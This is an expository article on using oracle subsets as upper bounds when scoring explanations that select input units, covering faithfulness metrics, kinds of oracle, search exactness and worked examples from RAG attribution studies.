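# Oracle subsets as upper bounds on explanation quality

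## Explanations that select inputs, and how they are scored

Many explanations of a machine-learning model's output select the words, image regions or documents in the input that supposedly mattered. Researchers who develop such explanations often judge a selection by comparing it with a reference selection that they take to be the best possible.

Suppose a user asks what year a bridge opened. A search component retrieves ten passages, and a language model reads them with the question and answers "1932". This setup is called retrieval-augmented generation. An explanation method then selects passages 3, 5 and 7 as the basis for the answer, and a researcher compares them with the three passages that "really" helped.

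Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran almost exactly this comparison on 100 general-knowledge and 100 biomedical questions, with ten passages for each question. They tested all 120 possible sets of three passages per question and measured how much removing each set lowered the probability of the model's original answer. The set whose removal lowered it most became the reference. On the general-knowledge questions, the most thorough explanation method found 70 to 78 percent of the reference passages, depending on the model, and the simplest found 54 to 57 percent.

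The passages that "really helped" there were the ones whose removal most affected this model's answer. Another researcher might have used a different reference, such as the passages that human readers marked as containing the answer, or those most likely to lead a model to the correct year. These references can disagree, so a method can score well against one and badly against another.

### Units, attributions, budgets and removal

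An *input unit* is a piece of the input that an experimenter can keep or remove. In the bridge case, the units are passages. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses sentences, though its method also accepts whole documents or single words. For images, the units are usually patches.

An *attribution* gives every unit a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the output. The simplest method in the Nematov experiment, leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time and uses the fall in the answer's probability as that passage's score. But if two passages both give the year 1932, removing either one changes little, because the other still supplies the year, so both get low scores. The most thorough method, the Shapley value, comes from cooperative game theory. It averages the effect of adding a passage over all combinations of the other passages, so duplicates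 share the credit. With ten passages, this requires running the model on all 1,024 subsets, so most practical methods sample. Even then, the credit is not always shared evenly. Nematov and colleagues found that the first of two near-duplicates got the higher score, and that swapping their order moved the higher score to the other passage.

The search component also ranks the passages, but its ranking does not show which passages influenced the answer. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, compared the ranking with Shapley-style attribution scores for the generated answer. They found that models often ignored the top-ranked document or relied mainly on a lower-ranked one. In some set-ups, these mismatches affected over 70 percent of queries.

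A *selected subset*, written R, is the set of units that an explanation identifies as important. Some methods produce R directly. Others produce an attribution, from which the evaluator takes the top-scoring units. The *budget* is the number of units R may contain, which is three in the bridge case. The choice of budget is seldom neutral. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the supporting evidence, sets the budget for each dataset to the average length of that evidence. A human judgement about length therefore affects even those scores that otherwise depend only on the model.

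The *removal rule* determines what the model receives in place of a removed unit. An experimenter can delete the unit, mask it, replace it, or average the output over several replacements. Deletion is natural for passages, since the model could just as well have received seven passages as ten. It is less natural for a word in the middle of a sentence, and an experimenter cannot simply delete a patch from an image. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, warn that replacing part of a natural input can create artefacts, or an input unlike anything in the training data. A fall in the model's score may then come much more from the strangeness of the input than from the missing information.

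### Faithful, plausible, useful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, and most later work follows this distinction. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on. *Plausibility* is how well it matches what people consider the right evidence. A third property, *usefulness*, applies to input units rather than explanations. It is how much a unit helps the model, or a predictor in general, reach the correct answer. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines a passage's usefulness as the model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy without it.

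An example from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, shows how plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness can differ. A model is asked "What is the capital of Germany?", and one retrieved passage says it is Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites that passage. The citation is plausible, but a language model will normally have learned the fact in training, and if it would have given the same answer without the passage, the citation is unfaithful. The passage is then also useless to this model on Zhang's definition, because the model is right with or without it, though it would be very useful to a model that had never learned the fact.

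The reverse happens too. Suppose the model misreads a passage and produces a false statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a search for supporting evidence may come back empty, whereas an attribution based on what caused the statement should lead to the misread passage. Naming that passage is faithful, although nobody would call it good evidence. (Terminology varies here: Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the passage also supports the statement. In the broader sense of Jacovi and Goldberg there is no such condition.)

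Cases like the Berlin one also occur in practice. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words of a model's answer into a passage that the model had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the change it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The citation moved to the passage with the planted words for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and for 3 percent on a web-based dataset. The test detects only citations that follow surface wording, so a citation that doesn't move may still be unfaithful for another reason.

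Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to establish because nobody can directly observe what an output depended on. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem, since researchers measure it through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

### Three things called "ground truth"

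Evaluators often say they compare an explanation with the ground truth, which can mean at least three different things. With some added details, the bridge case is an example where the three differ. Suppose the bridge opened in 1923. The year 1932 belongs to another bridge of the same name, which passage 5 describes. Passage 9 gives the right year and passage 7 covers both bridges, so human annotators marked 7 and 9 as the evidence.

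The *correct answer* is 1923. It is a fact about bridges and carries no information about which passages the model relied on.

The *annotated evidence*, passages 7 and 9, is where people would look for the answer. It is an imperfect guide even to usefulness. Zhang and colleagues tested four language models, and each did best with the passages that had proved useful to that model. The human-annotated passages were often second best.

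The *model's known mechanism* is what the output actually depended on, in this case mostly passage 5. With an ordinary model and ordinary data, no one knows this in advance. Experimenters can find it out, or come close, by building the data or the model so that they know which evidence matters. This gives them *planted ground truth*. FunnyBirds, one dataset that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on, consists of synthetic birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings, so an experimenter can remove a wing cleanly and record how the model's output changes.

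Planting evidence in the data does not guarantee that the trained model uses it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features that determine the label when the data are generated from the features that influence the trained model, which may have learned a spurious correlation instead. The catalogue of explanation metrics kept by DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, classifies comparison with human annotation as a test of plausibility. Comparison with synthetic data can test faithfulness if the data admit only one valid rationale. Both comparisons, according to the catalogue, assume that an accurate model uses the intended evidence. This assumption is weakest when the model could also predict the label from a shortcut in the data.

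### The scores

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write s(x) for the score that a model gives to its own output on the input x, such as the probability of the class it predicted. The class stays fixed when the evaluator changes the input. A model that generates text might write a different answer when given fewer passages, so evaluators feed it the original answer word by word and record the probability it assigns to each word. In the bridge case, s is always the probability of "1932", whether or not that year is correct.

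| Score | Calculation | Depends on | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | s(x) − s(only R kept) | the model's own output | lower |
| Comprehensiveness | s(x) − s(R removed) | the model's own output | higher |
| AOPC | average of s(x) − s(first i units removed), for i = 1 to N | the model's own output | higher, if the most important units go first |
| Precision | share of R that people marked as evidence | annotated evidence | higher |
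| Recall | share of the marked evidence that R contains | annotated evidence | higher |
| Subset accuracy | share of cases answered correctly from R alone | the correct answer | higher |

The definitions of *sufficiency* and *comprehensiveness* used here come from DeYoung and colleagues. Suppose the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.80 with all ten passages, 0.70 with only passages 3, 5 and 7, and 0.30 with those three removed. Sufficiency is then 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, and comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. Lower sufficiency is better, though some authors reverse the scale. The two scores can disagree. If passages 3 and 5 gave the same information, passage 3 alone might preserve the answer's probability (excellent sufficiency), while removing it might change nothing (no comprehensiveness). Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in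 opposite order.

*AOPC*, the area over the perturbation curve, scores an ordering, so it needs no budget. The evaluator removes units one by one, records the total fall in s after each step, and averages the falls. If passage 5 goes first, then 7, then 3, the falls might be 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, an average of 0.40 over the first three steps. In the order 3, 7, 5, they might be 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50, an average of 0.25. Both orders remove the same three passages, but the first scores higher because it starts with passage 5, the important one. The full AOPC continues through all ten passages. For long texts, DeYoung and colleagues save effort by removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words.

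*Precision* and *recall* measure overlap with annotated evidence. The explanation named passages 3, 5 and 7 and the annotators marked 7 and 9, so precision is one third and recall is one half. *Subset accuracy* is the share of cases in which the model gets the correct answer from the selected subset alone. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) distinguishes it from sufficiency, and the bridge question is an example where they differ. Given passage 9 alone, the model correctly answers "1923", so subset accuracy is perfect. But the probability of "1932", the output that needed explaining, drops to perhaps 0.05, so the sufficiency score is 0.75, close to the worst possible. Given passages 3, 5 and 7, the model gets the answer wrong, but the sufficiency score is good.

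The difference between a model's output and the correct answer is easy to overlook when the model is right, because the two coincide. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided correct answers, because wrong predictions need explaining just as much as right ones. Annotated evidence can't safely replace a test on the model either. On film reviews in ERASER, attention weights (the weights with which a network combines parts of its input) matched the human-marked words better than LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs on altered inputs. But LIME had the better comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). Carton and colleagues scored the human selections on six datasets and found a comprehensiveness of only 0.3 to 0.5 with their most accurate model.

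### Why evaluators want a ceiling

DeYoung and colleagues found that a random ordering of the words scored 0.058 on the same reviews, so LIME's 0.187 is a good deal better than chance. Such a baseline can matter a lot, because even an empty selection can score well. Carton and colleagues describe a model that detects personal attacks in online comments and predicts "no attack" even from a blank input. Annotators had marked nothing in one harmless comment, and this empty selection scored 0.971 on a sufficiency scale where 1 is perfect.

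A score above chance does not show how much better an explanation could have been. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Normalized AOPC* that an AOPC of 0.25 is high if the best attainable score is 0.3 and low if it is 0.8. They found average best attainable scores that far apart for two models on the same dataset. Without knowing the best attainable score, a researcher with a low score cannot tell whether the explanation method failed or whether no selection of inputs could have done much better.

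Finding the ceiling by trying every subset takes 120 runs of the model when choosing three passages out of ten, and about 17 trillion when choosing ten words out of a hundred. Researchers therefore often look for a shortcut, such as choosing the subset with the help of the annotated evidence and the correct answer, which are usually already in the dataset. Such a subset is easy to make and looks authoritative, but a test of faithfulness needs a ceiling on scores computed from the model's own output.

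## What an oracle subset is and when it is an upper bound

An *oracle subset* is a subset of input units chosen using information that the explanation method under test does not have. Formally, it is usually defined as the subset R* with the highest score M(R) among all subsets R of at most k units, where k is the budget and M is a metric on which higher is better.

The extra information enters through M. In the bridge case, M(R) might be the probability that the model answers "1923" when it reads only the passages in R. Setting up this calculation requires knowing that 1923 is the right year.

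Researchers also use "oracle" for selections that don't maximise anything, such as the passages annotators marked as evidence. It therefore helps to check what information was used to make an oracle and whether anyone searched for a maximum.

### Four kinds of oracle

An *annotation oracle* consists of the units that people marked as the right evidence. Prasad, Nie and colleagues built one in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (2020), for a task in which a model decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators had written examples that fooled a model, then explained in their own words why the correct label applied and why the model might have gone wrong. The simplest version of the oracle counts an input word as important if it also appears in the explanation and is not a common word such as "the".

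Prasad and colleagues compared these words with the attribution scores of integrated gradients, a method that adds up how strongly the output responds to each word as the input changes from blank to the real text. On examples that the models got wrong, the correlation (above a random baseline) was 0.21 for BERT-base and only 0.04 for RoBERTa-large, the more accurate model. They used this correlation to measure how closely each model behaves as people expect. An evaluator of attribution methods could equally interpret the 0.04 as a failure of integrated gradients. The annotations can't show which interpretation is right, because they contain no information about what RoBERTa-large did.

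A *label-aware oracle* is a subset chosen by someone who knows the correct answer for the case being scored. In the bridge case, this means choosing the passages that best lead the model to "1923", whatever it originally answered. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proves that a subset chosen this way can predict the correct answer better than the complete input does, a problem known as label leakage.

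Finding a *metric-optimal subset* requires access to the model but not the correct answer. The experimenter picks a metric that depends only on the model's output and searches for the subset with the best score. Nematov and colleagues did this by trying all 120 sets of three passages.

The same idea appears where the units are not parts of an input. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) studies which training examples influenced a prediction, and scores an attribution by how well it predicts the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data. Its "oracle" trains many such models and fits the attribution scores to their outputs, which may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs. *Measure Less, Know More* (Jain, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) considers measurements that a clinic or laboratory could order one at a time. Its oracle adds whichever measurement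 brings the model's internal representation closest to the one it would form from all of them. A clinic could not follow this rule because it would need to have taken every measurement already.

The last kind is *planted ground truth*, as in the synthetic birds. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) took sentences from film reviews, gave each a random label, and inserted a word such as "excellent" or "terrible" to match the label. A model that predicts these labels well must be using the inserted words, because the rest of the sentence carries no information about the label.

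| Kind of oracle | Information used | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation oracle | People's marks on the evidence | Precision and recall against those marks |
| Label-aware oracle | The correct answer, usually with the model's outputs | A score based on the correct answer, if the search is exact |
| Metric-optimal subset | The model's outputs on altered inputs | The metric that the search maximised, if the search is exact |
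| Planted ground truth | How the experimenters built the data or the model | Recovery of the planted units |

### Building a label-aware oracle greedily

To avoid trying every subset, researchers often build an oracle greedily, adding one unit at a time. For the bridge question, with a budget of three passages, this might go as follows.

1. Start with no passages. From memory alone, the model gives "1923" a probability of 0.10.
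2. Try each of the ten passages alone. Passage 9, which states the right year, raises the probability to 0.85. Passage 7, which covers both bridges, raises it to 0.40, and passage 5, about the wrong bridge, lowers it to 0.02. Keep passage 9.
3. Try each of the other nine alongside passage 9. Passage 7 now lowers the probability to 0.80, because it brings the other bridge back in. Passage 2, about the mayor who opened the right bridge, raises it to 0.90. Keep passage 2.
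4. Try each of the other eight alongside passages 9 and 2. None of them helps. If three is only a maximum, stop here. If the rules require exactly three passages, add the one that does the least harm.

Steps 2 to 4 take 27 runs of the model instead of 120, and choosing ten words out of a hundred takes 955 instead of about 17 trillion.

Passages 9 and 2 are a good basis for the right answer. But the oracle leaves out passage 5, which the model's actual answer mostly depended on, and passage 7, which the annotators marked.

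Greedy selection can also miss the maximum. Suppose there are six facts to cover and the budget is two documents. Document A covers facts 1 to 4, document B covers 1, 2 and 5, and document C covers 3, 4 and 6. The greedy method takes A first because it covers the most facts, and it then reaches only five facts whether it adds B or C, while B and C together cover all six.

When the metric is a count of facts, the loss from greedy selection is limited. Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026), in *Decompose, Estimate, Select*, built an oracle of this kind for a retrieval system. From 100 candidate documents, they repeatedly took the one that covered the most reference facts not yet covered, until they had ten. Adding a document never lowers the count, and a document adds less when those already chosen cover much of what it contains. For any metric with these two properties, greedy selection reaches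 at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the maximum.

The probability a model gives to an answer has neither property. Adding a passage can lower it, as passage 7 did in step 3, and two passages may raise it sharply together when neither helps alone. A greedy oracle built on a model's output therefore has no such guarantee.

### The upper-bound argument

A researcher who calls an oracle subset an upper bound is relying on four premises, whether or not the paper states them:

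1. *Same metric.* The evaluator scores the oracle subset and the explanation with the same M.
2. *Same conditions.* The removal rule and the scoring model are the same for both.
3. *Same candidates.* The explanation's subset is one that the search could have chosen, with the same units and the same budget.
4. *Exact maximisation.* No candidate scores higher than R*.

Therefore, no explanation in that class scores higher than R* on that metric, because each explanation's subset is one of the candidates and R* scores at least as high as every candidate. If this is true for each test case, it is also true for the average over all of them.

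The conclusion is only about the score M. To say that R* is the most faithful selection, the researcher needs another premise, that a higher M means greater faithfulness. The four premises don't support this one, and they can also be false.

### When the metric or the scoring model differs

When the metrics differ, another subset can score higher than the oracle. The bridge oracle, passages 9 and 2, leads the model to answer "1923". Sufficiency is measured against the original answer, "1932", so passages 3, 5 and 7 score much higher on it.

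A difference in the scoring model is harder to spot. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) allows a clean comparison because its exhaustive search finds the exact maximum on short inputs, typically of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer. Its supplement gives results on 500 short sentences from film reviews for two versions of the same classifier, one trained in the ordinary way and the other also trained on inputs with words missing. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 92.9 and 92.4 percent.

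The highest attainable comprehensiveness was 56.3 points on the ordinary model and 49.3 on the other. LIME scored 52.4 on the ordinary model. If an evaluator compared that score with the other model's maximum, LIME would appear to exceed an exact upper bound by about three points.

To limit the artefacts that removing parts of an input can cause, Jethani and colleagues train a surrogate model on randomly masked inputs and use it to score every explanation. A maximum found this way is an upper bound on the surrogate's scores. Whether it also bounds the original model's scores depends on how closely the two models agree on partial inputs, and comparing them only on complete inputs cannot establish that.

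The removal rule can also differ in small ways. Zhou and Shah delete words outright, which shifts the position of every later word. The searches in the supplement hide words from the network's attention (the mechanism that combines parts of the input) without changing any positions. Both used sentences from the same collection of film reviews, but the maximum from one set-up is not an upper bound for the other.

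### When the candidates differ

Jethani and colleagues give an example with three features in which the best subsets cannot come from any single ranking. Together, x1 and x2 predict the output perfectly, but neither is much use alone, while x3 alone predicts it almost perfectly. The best single feature is therefore x3, but the best pair is x1 and x2, which leaves out x3.

An attribution's top two features always include its top one, so if x3 ranks first, the subset for a budget of two cannot be x1 and x2.

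For example, suppose that x1 and x2 are independent coin flips and the output is "yes" when exactly one of them is heads. Either coin alone gives 50 percent accuracy, and both together give 100 percent. Suppose also that x3 matches the output 95 percent of the time.

| Selection | One feature | Two features | Three features | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best subset at each budget | 95% | 100% | 100% | 98.3% |
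| Ranking x3, x1, x2 | 95% | 95% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Ranking x1, x2, x3 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |

The best possible ranking scores 96.7 percent. If an evaluator searches for a new subset at every budget and compares an attribution with the results, even the best possible attribution will appear to fall short by 1.6 points. The oracle's average is still a valid upper bound, but it isn't a tight one. The best ranking's score is a fairer upper bound for a method that outputs a ranking.

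The same thing happens when the oracle has information that the method could never have had. Jain and colleagues study the difference in error between their oracle, which sees every measurement before choosing, and the best policy that must choose from the measurements taken so far. Some of that difference would remain however good the policy was. (Their oracle also looks only one step ahead, so it can itself miss the best set of measurements, just as x3 is the wrong first step towards x1 and x2.)

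The oracle can also err in the other direction if the explanation can choose from units that the search never considered. The oracle built by Tu and colleagues covered 85.8 percent of the reference facts with five documents, and the same share with ten. Since it always takes the document with the most new facts, its last five choices added nothing only because no document left among the 100 candidates covered anything more. The greedy oracle had therefore reached the exact maximum for ten documents, not just the guaranteed 63 percent of it. That maximum applies only to those 100 candidates. Documents outside the pool might have contained the other 14 percent of the facts, so a system that searched more widely could have beaten the oracle.

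### When the search is not exact

If a search might have missed the best subset, the highest score it finds is a *lower* bound on the maximum. The best subset scores at least that high, and may score higher by an unknown amount.

Zhou and Shah provide the clearest case for taking search seriously anyway. They used RoBERTa, a language model, to classify film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset. Their comprehensiveness measure is essentially AOPC, and their sufficiency measure is the corresponding average when words are added back in the same order, most important first. They searched for the ordering with the largest difference between the two.

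Their method, beam search, builds the ordering from the top. It tries every word in first place and keeps the 100 highest-scoring beginnings. It extends each of these with every possible second word, keeps the best 100 again, and continues until it has ranked every word. This works because the metric is a sum over steps, so even an unfinished ordering has a score.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
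|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 100 orderings kept | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| Beam search, 1 ordering kept | 0.717 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Random ordering | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search beat LIME, the best of the five existing methods tested, on both scores. It took 4.4 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.8 for LIME.

Keeping only one ordering amounts to greedy selection, which gave a comprehensiveness of 0.717. The wider search reached 0.740, so 0.717 is not an upper bound, and 0.740 may not be one either. Scores rose very little once the search kept more than ten orderings, which suggests that the maximum is near but does not prove it. And because Zhou and Shah maximised the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, another ordering might have a higher comprehensiveness and a worse sufficiency.

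They considered an exhaustive search impossible at the average length of 19 words, which allows about 10^17 orderings. An exact answer requires far fewer runs. Each step of the metric depends only on which words are present, so one can run the model once on each of the 2^19 subsets, about 524,000, and work out the best ordering from the results. This would be slow but feasible for a sample of sentences, and infeasible for a text of a hundred words.

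The supplement to the 2021 paper compares approximate searches with known maxima. The best search starts from random subsets of the right size, swaps one kept word for one hidden word at a time, and accepts a swap only if the score improves. With 1,000 runs of the model, it reached a comprehensiveness of 56.28 points against an exact maximum of 56.29 and matched the best possible sufficiency.

That is less impressive than it looks, because ten words have at most 252 subsets of any one size, so 1,000 runs could cover them all, and a purely random search scored 56.11. In a harder test, on a fact-checking dataset with texts of around 300 words, the swapping method was still improving when its 1,000 runs ended, so its final score was clearly below the maximum.

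Another search in the same comparison used gradients to predict which swap would help. It scored 45.7, well below LIME's 52.4. If it had been the only search available and someone had called its result the optimum, LIME would again have exceeded the "upper bound".

An oracle can also miss the maximum because it optimises a stand-in for the metric. Park and colleagues score attributions by rank correlation, but their "oracle" (the quotation marks are theirs) minimises squared error with a penalty on large scores.

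### From the best score to faithfulness

If all four premises hold, R* has the best attainable score. How informative this is depends on the metric, because a perfect score is very easy to obtain on some metrics.

Zhou and Shah prove a theorem that occlusion, which is leave-one-out applied to words, is already optimal on two published metrics. One metric is the rank correlation between a word's attribution score and the effect of removing that word. For occlusion, these are the same numbers, so the correlation is 1. The other metric records whether removing the top-ranked word changes the model's decision. With two classes, the proof is simple: if the loss of any single word can change the decision, then the loss of the word with the largest effect will. (With three or more classes there can be exceptions, because the word that costs the predicted class the most probability need not be the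 one whose loss lets another class overtake it.)

Occlusion scored perfectly on those metrics but had a comprehensiveness of only 0.509. One possible reason is redundancy. In Zhou and Shah's example, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", occlusion gives all three adjectives low scores, just as leave-one-out does with duplicate passages.

Every explanation method is optimal on some metric. Zhou and Shah observe that if a metric is defined as closeness to a method's own output, that method scores perfectly. Such a score is not evidence of faithfulness. An upper bound on comprehensiveness is more meaningful only if we have independent reasons to think that comprehensiveness tracks what the model relied on.

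A more common worry is Goodhart's law, which says that optimising a metric makes it a worse measure. An ordering found by search might score well because of quirks in the metric's formula or the model. Zhou and Shah tested for this in three ways.

Zhou and Shah first scored their optimised orderings on metrics that the search had not used. Removing words in the optimised order changed the model's decision after 25.2 percent of the words on average, compared with 28.1 percent for LIME. Removing only the top word changed the decision in 25.0 percent of cases, slightly less often than with LIME (25.5 percent) or occlusion (26.4 percent). The optimised orderings had a correlation of 0.438 with single-word effects, compared with 0.527 for LIME. They also scored worse on a metric that rewards a steady rise in the prediction as words are added back, but a random ordering scored best on that metric,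 and Zhou and Shah conclude that it is flawed.

The next test shuffled the orderings by adding random noise to the ranks. If a word had ranked highly only because of an unusual model output on one particular fragment of the sentence, a slightly different order should have lowered the score sharply. The optimised orderings lost comprehensiveness slightly faster than the others but were still the best after heavy shuffling.

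The last test used planted ground truth, with mixed results. When the planted evidence was a single word, the search always ranked it first, as did LIME and occlusion. When it was a whole sentence, inserted only into reviews with a positive label, 92 percent of the search's top-ranked words were planted, the best result of any method. But when both classes received a planted sentence, the search's figure dropped to 67 percent, while LIME and occlusion reached 72 percent. Even the plain gradient method, which had done worst on comprehensiveness among the real explanation methods, reached 70 percent. Zhou and Shah explain that removing words from a positive example does not turn it into a negative one, so the metric does not quite match the planted mechanism.

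The first two tests largely answer the worry about Goodhart's law, at least for one classifier and short sentences. The planted sentences are a counterexample to the extra premise, since orderings from methods that ignore the metric recovered more of the known evidence than orderings chosen to maximise it. Zhou and Shah also note that any method with access to the model can search for the best comprehensiveness, but not for the best match with planted evidence, because only the experimenters know what they planted.

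### Oracles with lower scores than their rivals

People sometimes expect an oracle to come out on top simply because it contains better information. Several published comparisons show otherwise.

Carton and colleagues used each model's own predictions to score human-marked evidence on sufficiency. The scores were often poor, and better models did not improve them. In five of six datasets, the marked words were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for much simpler classifiers such as logistic regression.

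A low sufficiency score can be the fault of the annotators or the model. In a fact-checking example about when an album came out, the annotators left out the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In another example, a man "sits" in one sentence and is "laying down" in the next. The annotators correctly marked these words as a contradiction, but the model had not learned to treat them as one, and sufficiency was 0.002.

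The same human selections could give quite different results when Carton and colleagues measured accuracy. On a reading-comprehension dataset, the model gave more correct answers from the marked sentences alone than from the full text, but on a dataset of sentence pairs, its accuracy fell considerably with the selections alone. Annotated evidence can therefore be close to an oracle for the correct answer on one dataset and far from it on another, and it is not an upper bound on sufficiency in either case.

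In retrieval research, the gap between two oracles can be very large. *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (Ju, Verberne and colleagues, 2025) introduced CRUX, a test based on human-written summaries that each cover several news articles. A language model turned each summary into a request for a report and a list of sub-questions, then judged which passages from the articles answered which sub-questions. The oracle passages were selected greedily to form a set that answers every sub-question. A smaller language model then wrote the reports.

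| Text | Sub-questions answered, DUC dataset | Sub-questions answered, Multi-News dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written summary | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Report from the oracle passages | 64.6% | 61.8% |
| Report from the best retrieval system | 44.6% | 46.4% |
| Report without any passages | 26.7% | 21.4% |

No selection of passages can cover more sub-questions than the oracle, which contains answers to all of them. But the model's output included less than two thirds of those answers. The human summary's score is not an upper bound for passage selection, because the summary isn't a selection of passages. The summary also had an advantage because the sub-questions came from it.

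Ju and colleagues call the reports written from the oracle passages an empirical upper bound. This is reasonable in that none of the retrieval systems they tried came within 15 points of them. But they chose passages that cover the sub-questions and didn't search for the ones that would give the model's best report, so another selection could do better.

An experiment by Tu and colleagues illustrates that possibility. They gave the same language model ten documents from the same pool and varied only how the documents were selected. The oracle's documents covered 88.8 percent of the reference facts, and those chosen by their own system covered 79.9 percent. (The oracle's figure is higher than the 85.8 percent above because this comparison leaves out two questions on which every system scored zero.) But the answers based on the oracle's documents conveyed 24.7 percent of the facts, compared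 with 26.6 percent for those based on the system's documents.

That small difference could easily be chance (p = 0.32), and Tu and colleagues do not say that their system is better than the oracle. They do show that a large advantage in retrieved facts brought no detectable gain in the answers. They suggest that a more varied set of documents forces a short answer to jump between unrelated points, but they did not test this. The oracle's information was also imperfect, because a language model had judged which documents contained which facts, and human assessors agreed with only about 69 percent of the links it found.

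A second "upper bound" in the same work scored below the system it was supposed to bound. The system generates sub-questions, estimates which documents answer them, and uses those estimates to select documents. To see how much better sub-questions could help, Tu and colleagues replaced them with the reference facts. At the cut-off where the system worked best, this lowered its ranking score from 0.702 to 0.675. The version with the reference facts reached 0.718 only with a much stricter cut-off. The estimates and the selection rule were still imperfect, so perfect information at one stage did not guarantee a better final result.

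*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) reports a reversal that is harder to interpret. A language model read a series of documents about a case and identified the reasons for its outcome. In the realistic condition, the model read each document with only the earlier ones as background. In the oracle condition, it also had the later ones. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.534 in the oracle condition and 0.587 in the realistic one.

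The test had only 33 cases, and Wu estimates that the difference amounts to about two of them. The oracle condition also used longer inputs, which may have distracted the model. Wu calls the result "confounded rather than explained".

Even if the reversal is real, it doesn't contradict the upper-bound argument. Adding options can't worsen the result of a search for the best subset, because the search can ignore the useless ones. Wu's oracle condition gave the model more text without any such search, and a model may do worse with more text.

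## Why the bound changes with the metric

The best subset on one metric can be the worst on another, and even on a single metric the highest attainable score varies from model to model. Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with four models small enough to work out by hand. Each takes four inputs that are either 1 or 0:

- f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄
- f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄
- f₃ = 0.7(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3(x₃ OR x₄)
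- f₄ = 0.7(x₁ AND x₂) + 0.3(x₃ AND x₄)

The expression x₁ OR x₂ equals 1 if at least one of the two inputs is 1, and x₁ AND x₂ equals 1 only if both are. Given the input (1, 1, 1, 1), all four models output 1.0. Removing an input means setting it to 0.

### The attainable range of each model

Edin and colleagues calculate both comprehensiveness and sufficiency as an AOPC over all four removals. For comprehensiveness, they first remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest. For sufficiency, they start with the lowest-ranked inputs, which is equivalent to averaging the earlier sufficiency score over several budgets. The highest AOPC from any removal order is therefore the best possible comprehensiveness, and the lowest is the best possible sufficiency.

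| Model | Order with the highest AOPC | Total falls | Highest AOPC | Order with the lowest AOPC | Total falls | Lowest AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | x₄, x₂, x₁, x₃ | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | x₃, x₁, x₂, x₄ | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.5 |
| f₂ | x₃, x₄, x₂, x₁ | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.9 | x₁, x₂, x₄, x₃ | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.35 |
| f₃ (OR) | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.6 | x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂ | 0, 0, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.325 |
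| f₄ (AND) | x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄ | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.925 | x₃, x₄, x₁, x₂ | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.65 |

In the two linear models, each input contributes exactly its coefficient, so the coefficients are the correct attribution. The correct attribution has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 on f₁ and 0.9 on f₂. It scores higher on f₂ only because f₂ relies mostly on one input, while f₁ relies on several.

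The inputs in each pair of the OR model are redundant. With a budget of two inputs, keeping one from each pair, such as x₁ and x₃, preserves the full output of 1.0, which is perfect sufficiency. But removing the same two inputs doesn't change the output, because x₂ and x₄ still produce it, so the subset's comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible. The best subset for comprehensiveness is x₁ and x₂, whose removal lowers the output by 0.7. Redundancy helps sufficiency because half the inputs can be removed without loss, but it hurts comprehensiveness because removing any single input has no effect.

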